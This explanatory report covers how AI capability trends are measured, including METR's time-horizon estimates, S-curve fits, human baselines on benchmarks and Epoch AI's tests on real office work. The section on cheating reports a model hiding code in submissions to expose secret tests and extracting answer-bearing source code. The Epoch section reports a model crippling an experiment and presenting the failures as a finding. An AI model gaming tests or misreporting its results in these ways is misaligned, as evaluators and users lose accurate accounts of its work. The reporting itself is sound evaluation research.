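METR's first data set covered models from GPT-2 in 2019 to early 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and METR forecast that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. At the time, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

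In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes 228 tasks instead of 170, with 31 instead of 14 that take people eight hours or more. The new tasks changed the estimated speed of progress:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
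| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row barely reflects the new tasks, because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, the doubling time is shorter for more recent models on both sets of tasks. This fits the acceleration that Epoch AI found on its index, although the last row covers less than two years and few models.

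The choice of tasks matters nearly as much as the choice of period. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with the old tasks (138 minutes against 8.5), and 59 times as long with the new ones (214 minutes against 3.6). METR had no fixed rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed task lengths. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by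 a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data.

### The case for an S-curve

Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the same data could equally well show growth that was about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that had led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

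horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

where γ is the plateau. The fitted curve had its inflection point, where growth in hours per month starts to shrink, on 6 June 2025. That was eight months before the paper appeared. METR had said that a fit of this kind put the inflection far in the future.

They also proposed a formula with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b stands for the abilities of the base model and r for what training in reasoning adds. Both follow S-curves over time, and r is zero for models without such training. The idea is that base models improved quickly and then slowed just as reasoning began to add gains, so the total kept rising on the same trend. The fit puts the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024 and that of r at 6 June 2026. Developers would need another breakthrough to keep growth exponential after that.

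Ge and colleagues back the idea with a theorem about the product of several S-curves with equally spaced inflection points. The product grows roughly exponentially at first, slows as the component curves level off one by one, and flattens after the last. The theorem uses a simplified formula without the "1 +", so the product's percentage growth can only fall over time. METR's data show growth speeding up, which requires a new component to start contributing partway through, as reasoning does in the full formula.

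### How good the fit was

The paper compares the curves by their squared errors in predicting the horizons. The table gives the square roots, which show the typical size of an error. These figures must be in minutes, since no horizon in the data is longer than three hours.

| Curve | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 18 |
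| Two parts, each a flexible curve | 23 |
| Two parts, each an exponential | 54 |

These are errors on the same 15 models the researchers used for fitting, so they do not show how well any curve predicts. The comparison also favours the single S-curve, the only one the researchers fitted by minimizing this error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

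Measuring errors in minutes also gives recent models nearly all the weight. A curve that predicts twice GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes is off by 5.4 minutes, but one that predicts twice GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes is off by 173. After squaring, the second error counts about 1,000 times as much. The years in which horizons grew from seconds to minutes can therefore have almost no effect on such a fit, and its plateau depends on a handful of models from 2025.

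METR replies to proposals of this kind that a logistic curve fits poorly as long as growth shows no sign of slowing, and that fitting only its left side can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes". Early benchmark scores are a weak guide to the ceiling for the same reason. METR's old-suite estimates for 2025 show how large the effect can be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out about four and a half months apart, with horizons of 56, 109 and 173 minutes. An S-curve through those three points levels off at about 280 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon of 289 minutes. If it replaces GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the third point, no S-curve fits, because the horizon grows 1.9-fold in the first interval and 2.7-fold in the second, and the growth factor of an S-curve can only shrink.

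### What later models did to the plateau

The plateau in the single S-curve's formula is twice the height at the inflection, which falls on 6 June 2025. The leading models released on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the plateau must be about 200 minutes.

When the paper appeared, METR had already published a longer horizon than that, for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's list of models ends just before it. That estimate alone was too uncertain to settle much, with a 95 percent interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR's next estimate, for Opus 4.6, was clearer. METR added the model in February 2026 and, after correcting a calculation error in early March, put its horizon at about 12 hours. By then METR was using the new tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the plateau by 55 percent as well gives about five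 hours, which is less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6 and roughly the lower end of its interval.

METR's estimates for recent models also show the doubling time getting shorter, while the logistic curve implies it should have grown. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value by the inflection point, so the doubling time should have been twice as long by June 2025.

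The single S-curve has therefore failed as a forecast, though Ge and colleagues said that they were not trying to provide a rigorous one and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They are still right that a run of exponential growth cannot rule out a later plateau. METR's remark about asymptotes supports this point as much as it undermines their fit, because if the left side of an S-curve is too little data to estimate a ceiling, it is also too little to rule one out.

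### Running out of long tasks

METR's measurements became unreliable in 2026 because the models it tested were becoming too capable for its tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. The longest tasks in its suite take about 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the lengths of the rest.

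The next table shows how sensitive the result becomes. For simplicity, all 31 long tasks count as eight-hour tasks, and β is again 0.6.

| Success on the long tasks | Tasks solved, out of 31 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 22 | 21 hours |
| 80% | about 25 | 40 hours |
| 90% | about 28 | 101 hours |

Solving three more tasks doubles the horizon, and solving another three multiplies it by 2.5. If a model solved every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon. The horizon scale has no maximum, but the set of tasks is finite, so as a model comes close to solving them all, its estimated horizon becomes very uncertain instead of levelling off.

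In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. The estimate's interval covers about three and a half doublings, or almost a year of progress at the rate seen since 2024.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The graph stopped there because the test could no longer measure improvement reliably, though readers could have mistaken this for a plateau.

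### When the model cheats

METR's next attempt showed a second weakness, which is that models can cheat. METR (2026) ran the suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In some cases, the model put hidden code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another case, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

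METR had always checked for such behaviour, using automatic searches and human reviewers, and corrected the scores. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the correction largely determined the result. According to *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the estimates ranged from 11.3 to 270 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 11,400 hours, the latter being more than five years of full-time work.

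The two estimates differ by a factor of 24, but with a β of 0.6, they correspond to success on 57 and 95 percent of eight-hour tasks. Disagreement over whether a dozen successes were honest would be enough to explain the gap. Neither estimate is obviously right, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting every such run as a failure may therefore underestimate its ability, while counting them all as successes credits it with work it did not do.

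### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its evaluations of abilities that could speed up AI research, and the rest of the title warns that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement, where the models did worse.

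Horizons have continued to grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold per year.

A horizon of a working week fits the earlier measurements well. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months after that, it would have reached about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Cotra estimated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of a little less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

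A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 89 days in January's estimate for models since 2024. This difference does not establish a slowdown, because changing the tasks alone can produce a difference of that size. In January, METR's old tasks gave 109 days and its new tasks gave 89 days for the same period.

The update is also the first chance to check the two-part formula, whose predicted inflection is in June 2026. At the inflection, r is at half of its maximum, so even if it then rises to the maximum, the factor 1 + γ₂ × r can at most double. The base part had its own inflection in 2024 and should add little, so the horizon should not grow much beyond twice its June 2026 level. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach twice that level in late September and almost four times that level by the end of the year. However, the June measurements are too uncertain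 to be a firm starting point, since one of them ranges from 11 to 270 hours. If growth continues at the reported pace well into 2027, the formula will fit the data only with a third component for some new breakthrough, and a formula that can be extended whenever growth continues cannot be used to predict when growth will stop.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's graph, a jump from 3 to 30 minutes looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks to test whether the two jumps are equally hard for AI models to achieve.

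METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. In their main analysis, they used item response theory to estimate how difficult each task is for AI from which models solve it, and at the same time fitted a curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve can rise at different rates but can never fall. They also allowed for the fact that tasks of the same type tend to be similarly hard, and that repeated runs of one model on one task tend to end the same way. All of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83 percent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 percent that METR's formula predicts if runs are independent.

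Difficulty for AI was almost the same for all tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily with length outside that range. A 20-minute task is thus hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. A slight improvement can take a model from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, and the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes requires much less improvement than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

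To test their curve, the researchers divided the 79 types of task into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. On average, their method was more accurate than METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, many of them from the time of GPT-4. The two methods gave nearly the same curves for the strongest models, so the reanalysis changes the graph's earlier points more than its most recent ones.

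It also leaves the overall trend intact. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth, and neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate a horizon, so the method does not force the points onto a line. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch covers only part of the range, while a model's ability depends on its results on every task. METR's estimates may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of the human time they are supposed to represent, and that ability has risen along the same nearly straight line.

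Difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If two-week tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-day ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models, whereas a steep rise in difficulty at some length would make horizons stall while the models continue to improve. A bend in METR's graph could therefore come from the tasks rather than the models, as it can on an ordinary benchmark. An analyst who estimates difficulty separately, as Nguyen and Fithian did, could tell which caused the bend, but only with enough tasks of the right length.

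The time humans take to do a task is also a less useful measure outside software. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found that it poorly predicted AI success on questions about videos, and another group found the same for a broad range of tasks from the economy. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that some other property of a task may be a better measure for robots.

### Converting the capability index into hours

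METR measures only some models, so forecasters also estimate horizons from Epoch AI's index. If both the index and the logarithm of the horizon rise in a nearly straight line over time, each index point should correspond to a fixed percentage increase in the horizon.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5 gives a rough conversion between index points and time horizons. The models are about 25 points apart, and their horizons on METR's January scale are 3.5 and 214 minutes, a difference of just under six doublings. Each doubling therefore corresponds to a little over 4 points. The index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 3.6 months, the same as the figure from November.

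The conversion is much less reliable for single models, as the following estimates show. They start from GPT-5, at 150 points, and use two plausible values for the number of points per doubling.

| Model | Index value | Horizon at 4.25 points per doubling | Horizon at 5 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 80 hours | 50 hours |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 180 hours | 100 hours |

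The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is closer to the lower estimate. The gap between the two estimates grows with every point on the index, and both depend on the relation between the index and the horizon staying the same well beyond the range in which anyone has measured it reliably.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such conversions with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would suggest, and concludes that the popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

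The gap in level is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and people's unwritten knowledge of the project. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a 33-fold gap is about one and a half orders of magnitude. A forecaster who converts an index value into hours should therefore read the result as hours of work on tasks like METR's. The difference in growth is harder to reconcile with METR's results, because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. Four months of data from one company is too little to show whether progress on everyday work is falling further behind.

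## Comparisons with human performance

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. On most other benchmarks, the human result is a horizontal line on the graph, and many readers expect models' scores to level off as they near it. If human ability did limit AI, scores would level off there even on a test where much higher scores were possible. Checking this takes care because the height of the line depends on whom the researchers tested and how.

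### Where SuperGLUE's human score comes from

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) presented eight language tasks to replace GLUE, an earlier collection that had been a useful test for little more than a year. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human estimate of 87.1. On SuperGLUE, people averaged 89.8 and the researchers' best system averaged 71.5. Models closed that gap in less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists a Microsoft model at 90.3, and warns that a higher average does not mean a higher score on every task.

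The figure of 89.8 combines results from several groups of people, tested in different ways. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced how researchers had obtained each result. The table shows five of the tasks, with the highest score on each among the five leading systems at the time.

| Task | Who answered, and how researchers combined the answers | Pay per hour | People | Best system |
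|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | Average over four sets of 100 questions | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph | Majority vote of four native speakers | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Does one text imply another? | Majority vote of five people on 500 questions | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Fill in a name missing from a news story | 2,257 online workers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
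| Yes-or-no questions | Majority vote of five online workers on 100 questions | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |

How people's answers are combined can change the human score by more than the gap between people and machines. If five people each get 80 percent of two-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote gets 94 percent right. The 80.0 in the first row is an average of individual scores, so a vote might have raised it considerably, though by less than 14 points because people tend to get the same questions wrong.

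The samples were also small. The workers in the last row answered 100 of the test's 3,245 questions, so their score has a standard error of about 3 points, nearly as large as the best system's lead. On two other tasks, people got a perfect score on 100 questions, which a group that is right 97 percent of the time would do about once in twenty attempts.

Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay, especially at $3.60 an hour, reduced human scores, but they did not test this by paying anyone more. On SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, the researchers advised workers to spend two minutes answering five questions. They then graded one person's answers against the others' answers, which probably made the human score too low. The best system beat that score by 8.3 points.

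The systems also had the advantage of being trained on examples from the same collections as the test questions, so they could pick up the question writers' habits. On some tests of whether one text implies another, models did surprisingly well without seeing the first text. Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence in 2023 that systems had surpassed people or that people were still better.

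### Experts, non-experts and missing details

Whether a model outperforms humans on GPQA depends on which humans it is compared with. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs score 65 percent. Skilled people from other fields score 34 percent even with access to the web, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55 percent in Epoch AI's runs, well above the non-experts but well below the experts.

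The expert figure is uncertain. The 65 percent appears to refer to the full set of 448 questions, and other published figures for experts on the 198 Diamond questions are about 70 and 81 percent. The designers selected those questions partly because the experts who checked them had answered correctly, which raises the experts' score. But the leading models' scores did not level off at any of these figures, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 percent.

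Readers often cannot tell what kind of human baseline a report uses. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Tedeschi and colleagues also want each person's answers published, so that anyone can work out the best person's score as well as the average.

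### The argument for a human ceiling

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes as often as people make them. A model trained this way therefore seems unable to exceed human performance, and its progress should slow as it approaches that level.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this claim. Suppose k experts supply the training data, and each is equally likely to have answered any given question x. A perfectly trained model gives each answer y the average of the experts' probabilities:

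f(y|x) = (1/k) × Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model picks its answers at random with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

The proof assumes that every expert answers every kind of question equally often. In real text, however, physicists write most of the physics, and the researchers accept that a model might then outperform every individual expert. More importantly, a model doesn't have to pick its answers at random.

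### How averaging can beat every expert

Developers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how strongly its output is weighted towards its most likely answers. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. This works like a majority vote among the people who wrote the training data, and it removes mistakes that differ from person to person.

If ten specialists each knew a different one of ten subjects perfectly and guessed among four options in the other nine, each would score 32.5 percent overall. In every subject, 32.5 percent of their answers would be right, and each wrong option would get 22.5 percent. A model that copied these frequencies would also score 32.5 percent, but one that always picked the most common answer would score 100 percent.

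Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained three small models, each with 50 million parameters, on games from the website Lichess. The first model's training games were all by players rated up to 1,000, about the level of a beginner. The limits for the other two models were 1,300 and 1,500. The training data included the moves and result of each game but not the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

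With a temperature near zero, the first two models reached a rating of around 1,500, well above every player they had learned from, but the third did not surpass its players. Averaging thus added nearly 500 points to the weakest group's level, about 200 to the middle group's and nothing to the strongest group's. The lower temperature helped mostly in a small number of positions, where it made blunders less likely.

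The researchers attribute this to stronger players choosing more similar moves, which leaves less random error to remove. They found that this similarity rose with the rating limit. But all three models were equally small, so their size may also have kept them near 1,500. Averaging raises the limit set by human performance but doesn't remove it, because it cannot correct a mistake that most people make. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated experts to study two other ways a model could outperform the experts it learns from: choosing the right expert's skill for each question and generalising from the skills in the data.

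### Learning without human examples

The argument's main premise doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as winning a game of Go, and not for resembling people. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a new version, which learned only by playing against itself, won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie.

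In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give the Go program AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,135 and the human champion 3,800. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, so with a gap of 1,335 points, the champion could expect to win about one game in 2,000. Ratings this far above any human opponent's are imprecise, but no plausible error would bring the program down to human level.

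Proof-checking programs provide a similar training signal in mathematics. They accept any valid proof, including one that no person has thought of, so the signal does not run out when a model becomes as good as the people who set the problems. It can still run out, for example if the model solves every training problem or none of them.

### Where people supply the only signal

The human-ceiling argument still applies to work that only people can judge. A model trained on people's ratings can produce better work than the raters could, because people can often recognise a better essay than they could write. Averaging many raters' opinions can also help. But once the raters cannot tell which of two answers is better, their ratings no longer push the model toward the better one, and further training may only teach it what they happen to like. The ceiling therefore depends on how well people can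 recognise quality, and it may be well above what they can produce.

Physics research may be a partial example. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents lack physicists' "taste" in problems. When physicists ask agents for new research questions, the agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They are also poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. No program can check whether a question is interesting, and physicists themselves only partly agree on this. This fits the argument, but the researchers are describing their own experience and could not put numbers on it. Their account also doesn't show that the weakness will last, since developers may have put less effort into training this skill.

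### How long AI took to pass the best people

Human performance ranges from beginners to world champions. AI Impacts, a research project that studies past progress in AI, estimated how long programs took to cross that range in several fields.

| Field | Period | Years from beginner to top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | from 1998 | about 21, to high professional level |
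| Recognising images (ImageNet) | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, also reports that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the range of human skill. Such long crossings can make steady progress look like a slowdown at human level. For several decades, chess programs beat some people and lost to others, so the answer to whether they had reached human level stayed the same even as they improved.

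How fast progress seems also depends on the starting point. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, Go programs reached the level of beating a world champion twenty years after they were losing to children even with a large head start, but only six months after they had never won a professional game.

Chess has the best data on whether the curve bent. The ratings in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) give these averages:

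| Period | Best program's rating | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 to 2006, up to the best human level | from about 800 to 2,902 | 43 points |
| 2006 to 2020, above it | from 2,902 to 3,558 | 47 points |

The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. Programs' ratings rose past that without slowing and went on to exceed it by more than 600 points. The 1957 rating is a rough estimate, but starting from 1,000 instead of 800 would lower the first average only to 39.

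Thompson and colleagues explain why the climb was so steady. A chess program looks ahead, and the number of positions it must check grows exponentially with each further move. With ten options per turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Computing power also grew exponentially, so programs could look further ahead at a steady pace, and the same arithmetic applied when they reached the world champion's level.

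In their data, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. The programs' computing power grew by 38 percent a year, which accounts for about 34 of the 38 points they gained annually. If that growth had stopped, the rating curve would have flattened, whether the programs were then above or below the best people. However, individual programs' ratings typically differed from the fitted line by about 180 points, so these data alone could not rule out a modest flattening.

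On ImageNet, progress appeared to slow soon after programs passed people. Programs could name up to five categories for each picture, and the lowest error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 4.5 percent in 2015. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that accuracy kept rising until 2020, but more slowly. But after 2015, accuracy could rise by at most 4.5 percentage points. *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017) withdrew an earlier claim that image recognition was slowing, because the logarithm of the error rate had fallen at a roughly constant pace from 2010 to 2016. That period includes only about a year after programs passed people, too little to show what happened later.

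The human level on ImageNet is also poorly measured. For beginners, AI Impacts used five volunteers, who had no time limit and scored between 74 and 89 percent. The benchmark for trained people came from the better of two people, who got 5.1 percent of 1,500 images wrong. That error rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, as large as the program's lead in 2015.

These histories come from fields in which AI did overtake people, so they cannot show how often AI stalls below human level. Most of these fields are games, in which a program can determine the winner. The histories are good evidence that AI progress does not generally stop at human level, but weak evidence about fields that depend on human judgement.

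### When the solver is better than the answer key

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can hide that a model has surpassed the people who wrote it. Suppose an expert writes 100 problems and an answer key with six wrong answers. Graded against that key, the expert would score 100 percent, while a solver who answered every problem correctly would score 94 percent.

Chandra and colleagues came across this effect in physics. They asked specialists for unpublished problems close to current research, with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. Many contributors changed the set-up of a calculation from one of their recent papers, for instance by moving it from five dimensions to four. The 50 resulting problems cover topics from fluid flow to black holes. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

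The researchers converted the answers to numbers so that a program could grade them, and ran five AI agents on the problems without hints. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the other three solved between 21 and 34. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature.

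Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then consulted the experts who had written those problems. In every case the expert found a subtle error in the original solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If there were four such problems, for example, Astra would first have scored 90 percent. Without experts to correct the answer key, the score would have stayed there, and a reader would have concluded that the model still fell short of the people who wrote the test.

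The only problem it failed asks for an equation that produces a given curve. None of the five agents solved it. The person who wrote the problem started from the equation, which the agents could not have known.

The score has some weaknesses. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition. Some experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so the researchers cannot rule out that answers had leaked. A review prompted by disagreements would miss any error that Astra and the expert both made. The researchers did not time other physicists on the same problems, so the comparison with people rests on the contributors' own work and estimates.

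Even with a flawless answer key, the test would have been limited because Chandra and colleagues chose only problems that an expert had already solved. They describe these problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a new case. A score of 49 out of 50 shows that Astra can do nearly all of these calculations, but it does not show whether Astra can solve problems that experts could not.

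### A result that no answer key contained

Researchers need unsolved problems, and a way to check the solutions, to test whether AI can go beyond what people know. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper explaining them. The next day, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof.

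No benchmark with an answer key could have included this task, because nobody had the proof to put in the key. Lean lets a computer check proofs, so checking this one did not require a better mathematician.

A pass-or-fail test made up of this one problem would also have given little warning that Claude would solve it, because Claude would have scored zero in August and full marks three months later. Yet in August, Anthropic had described a new result about the zeros of the zeta function, which is central to the hypothesis. Claude found that result after someone asked it to resolve the hypothesis itself, which it could not do.

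The two attempts took place under different conditions, and the proof was joint work. Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might fit together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that a mathematician and a model together did what no mathematician had managed alone, but not how far the model would have got by itself. Other results depended less on expert guidance. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved several important open problems in mathematics, and that some of the people who prompted them had no formal mathematical expertise.

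## Tests on open-ended work

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so a competent person has to judge the result. A computer could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can reliably tell whether a research plan is worth carrying out or whether a chart shows what it is meant to show. Models that score near the maximum on other tests do much worse on this kind of work. OpenAI reports near-perfect scores for GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, puzzle games and cybersecurity. But when Epoch AI gave the model tasks from its own office, the results would have been rejected or sent back for revision if an employee had submitted them.

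### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of Ho's regular work tasks and judged the results personally. The agents failed every task, but Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade. Ho argued that benchmarks keep running into the same bottlenecks, and that people should test AI more often on their actual work, even if the grading is subjective.

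*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger version in October, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders used a rubric of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees' work. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65 percent.

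In November 2026, Hong reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in hand grading and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level when they analysed a data centre.

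Most of the failures were errors of judgement. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Hong and colleagues describe a small experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models in October. It set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in too much information, while a human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

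A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI can take over 65 percent of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier criteria, and that a person still has to find and fix every mistake. The arithmetic of many-step tasks also applies. Suppose a task has ten criteria, and a model meets each independently with the same probability.

| Share of criteria met | Chance of meeting all ten |
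|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, a model that meets 82 percent of the criteria would still fail all 11 tasks about one time in five. A model that completes no tasks may therefore be fairly close to the standard, and successes could become common quickly. But if a model always meets the same eight easy criteria and misses the same two hard ones, it will never complete a task, even though it meets 80 percent of the criteria.

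The two measures also differ widely on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis that simulates office projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered over thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 percent of the tasks.

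The choice of tasks also affects Epoch AI's headline result that no model met the standard on any task. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it removes every task that models learn to do, the headline result will stay true of the leading models as long as any tasks remain, so the average score is a better guide to progress.

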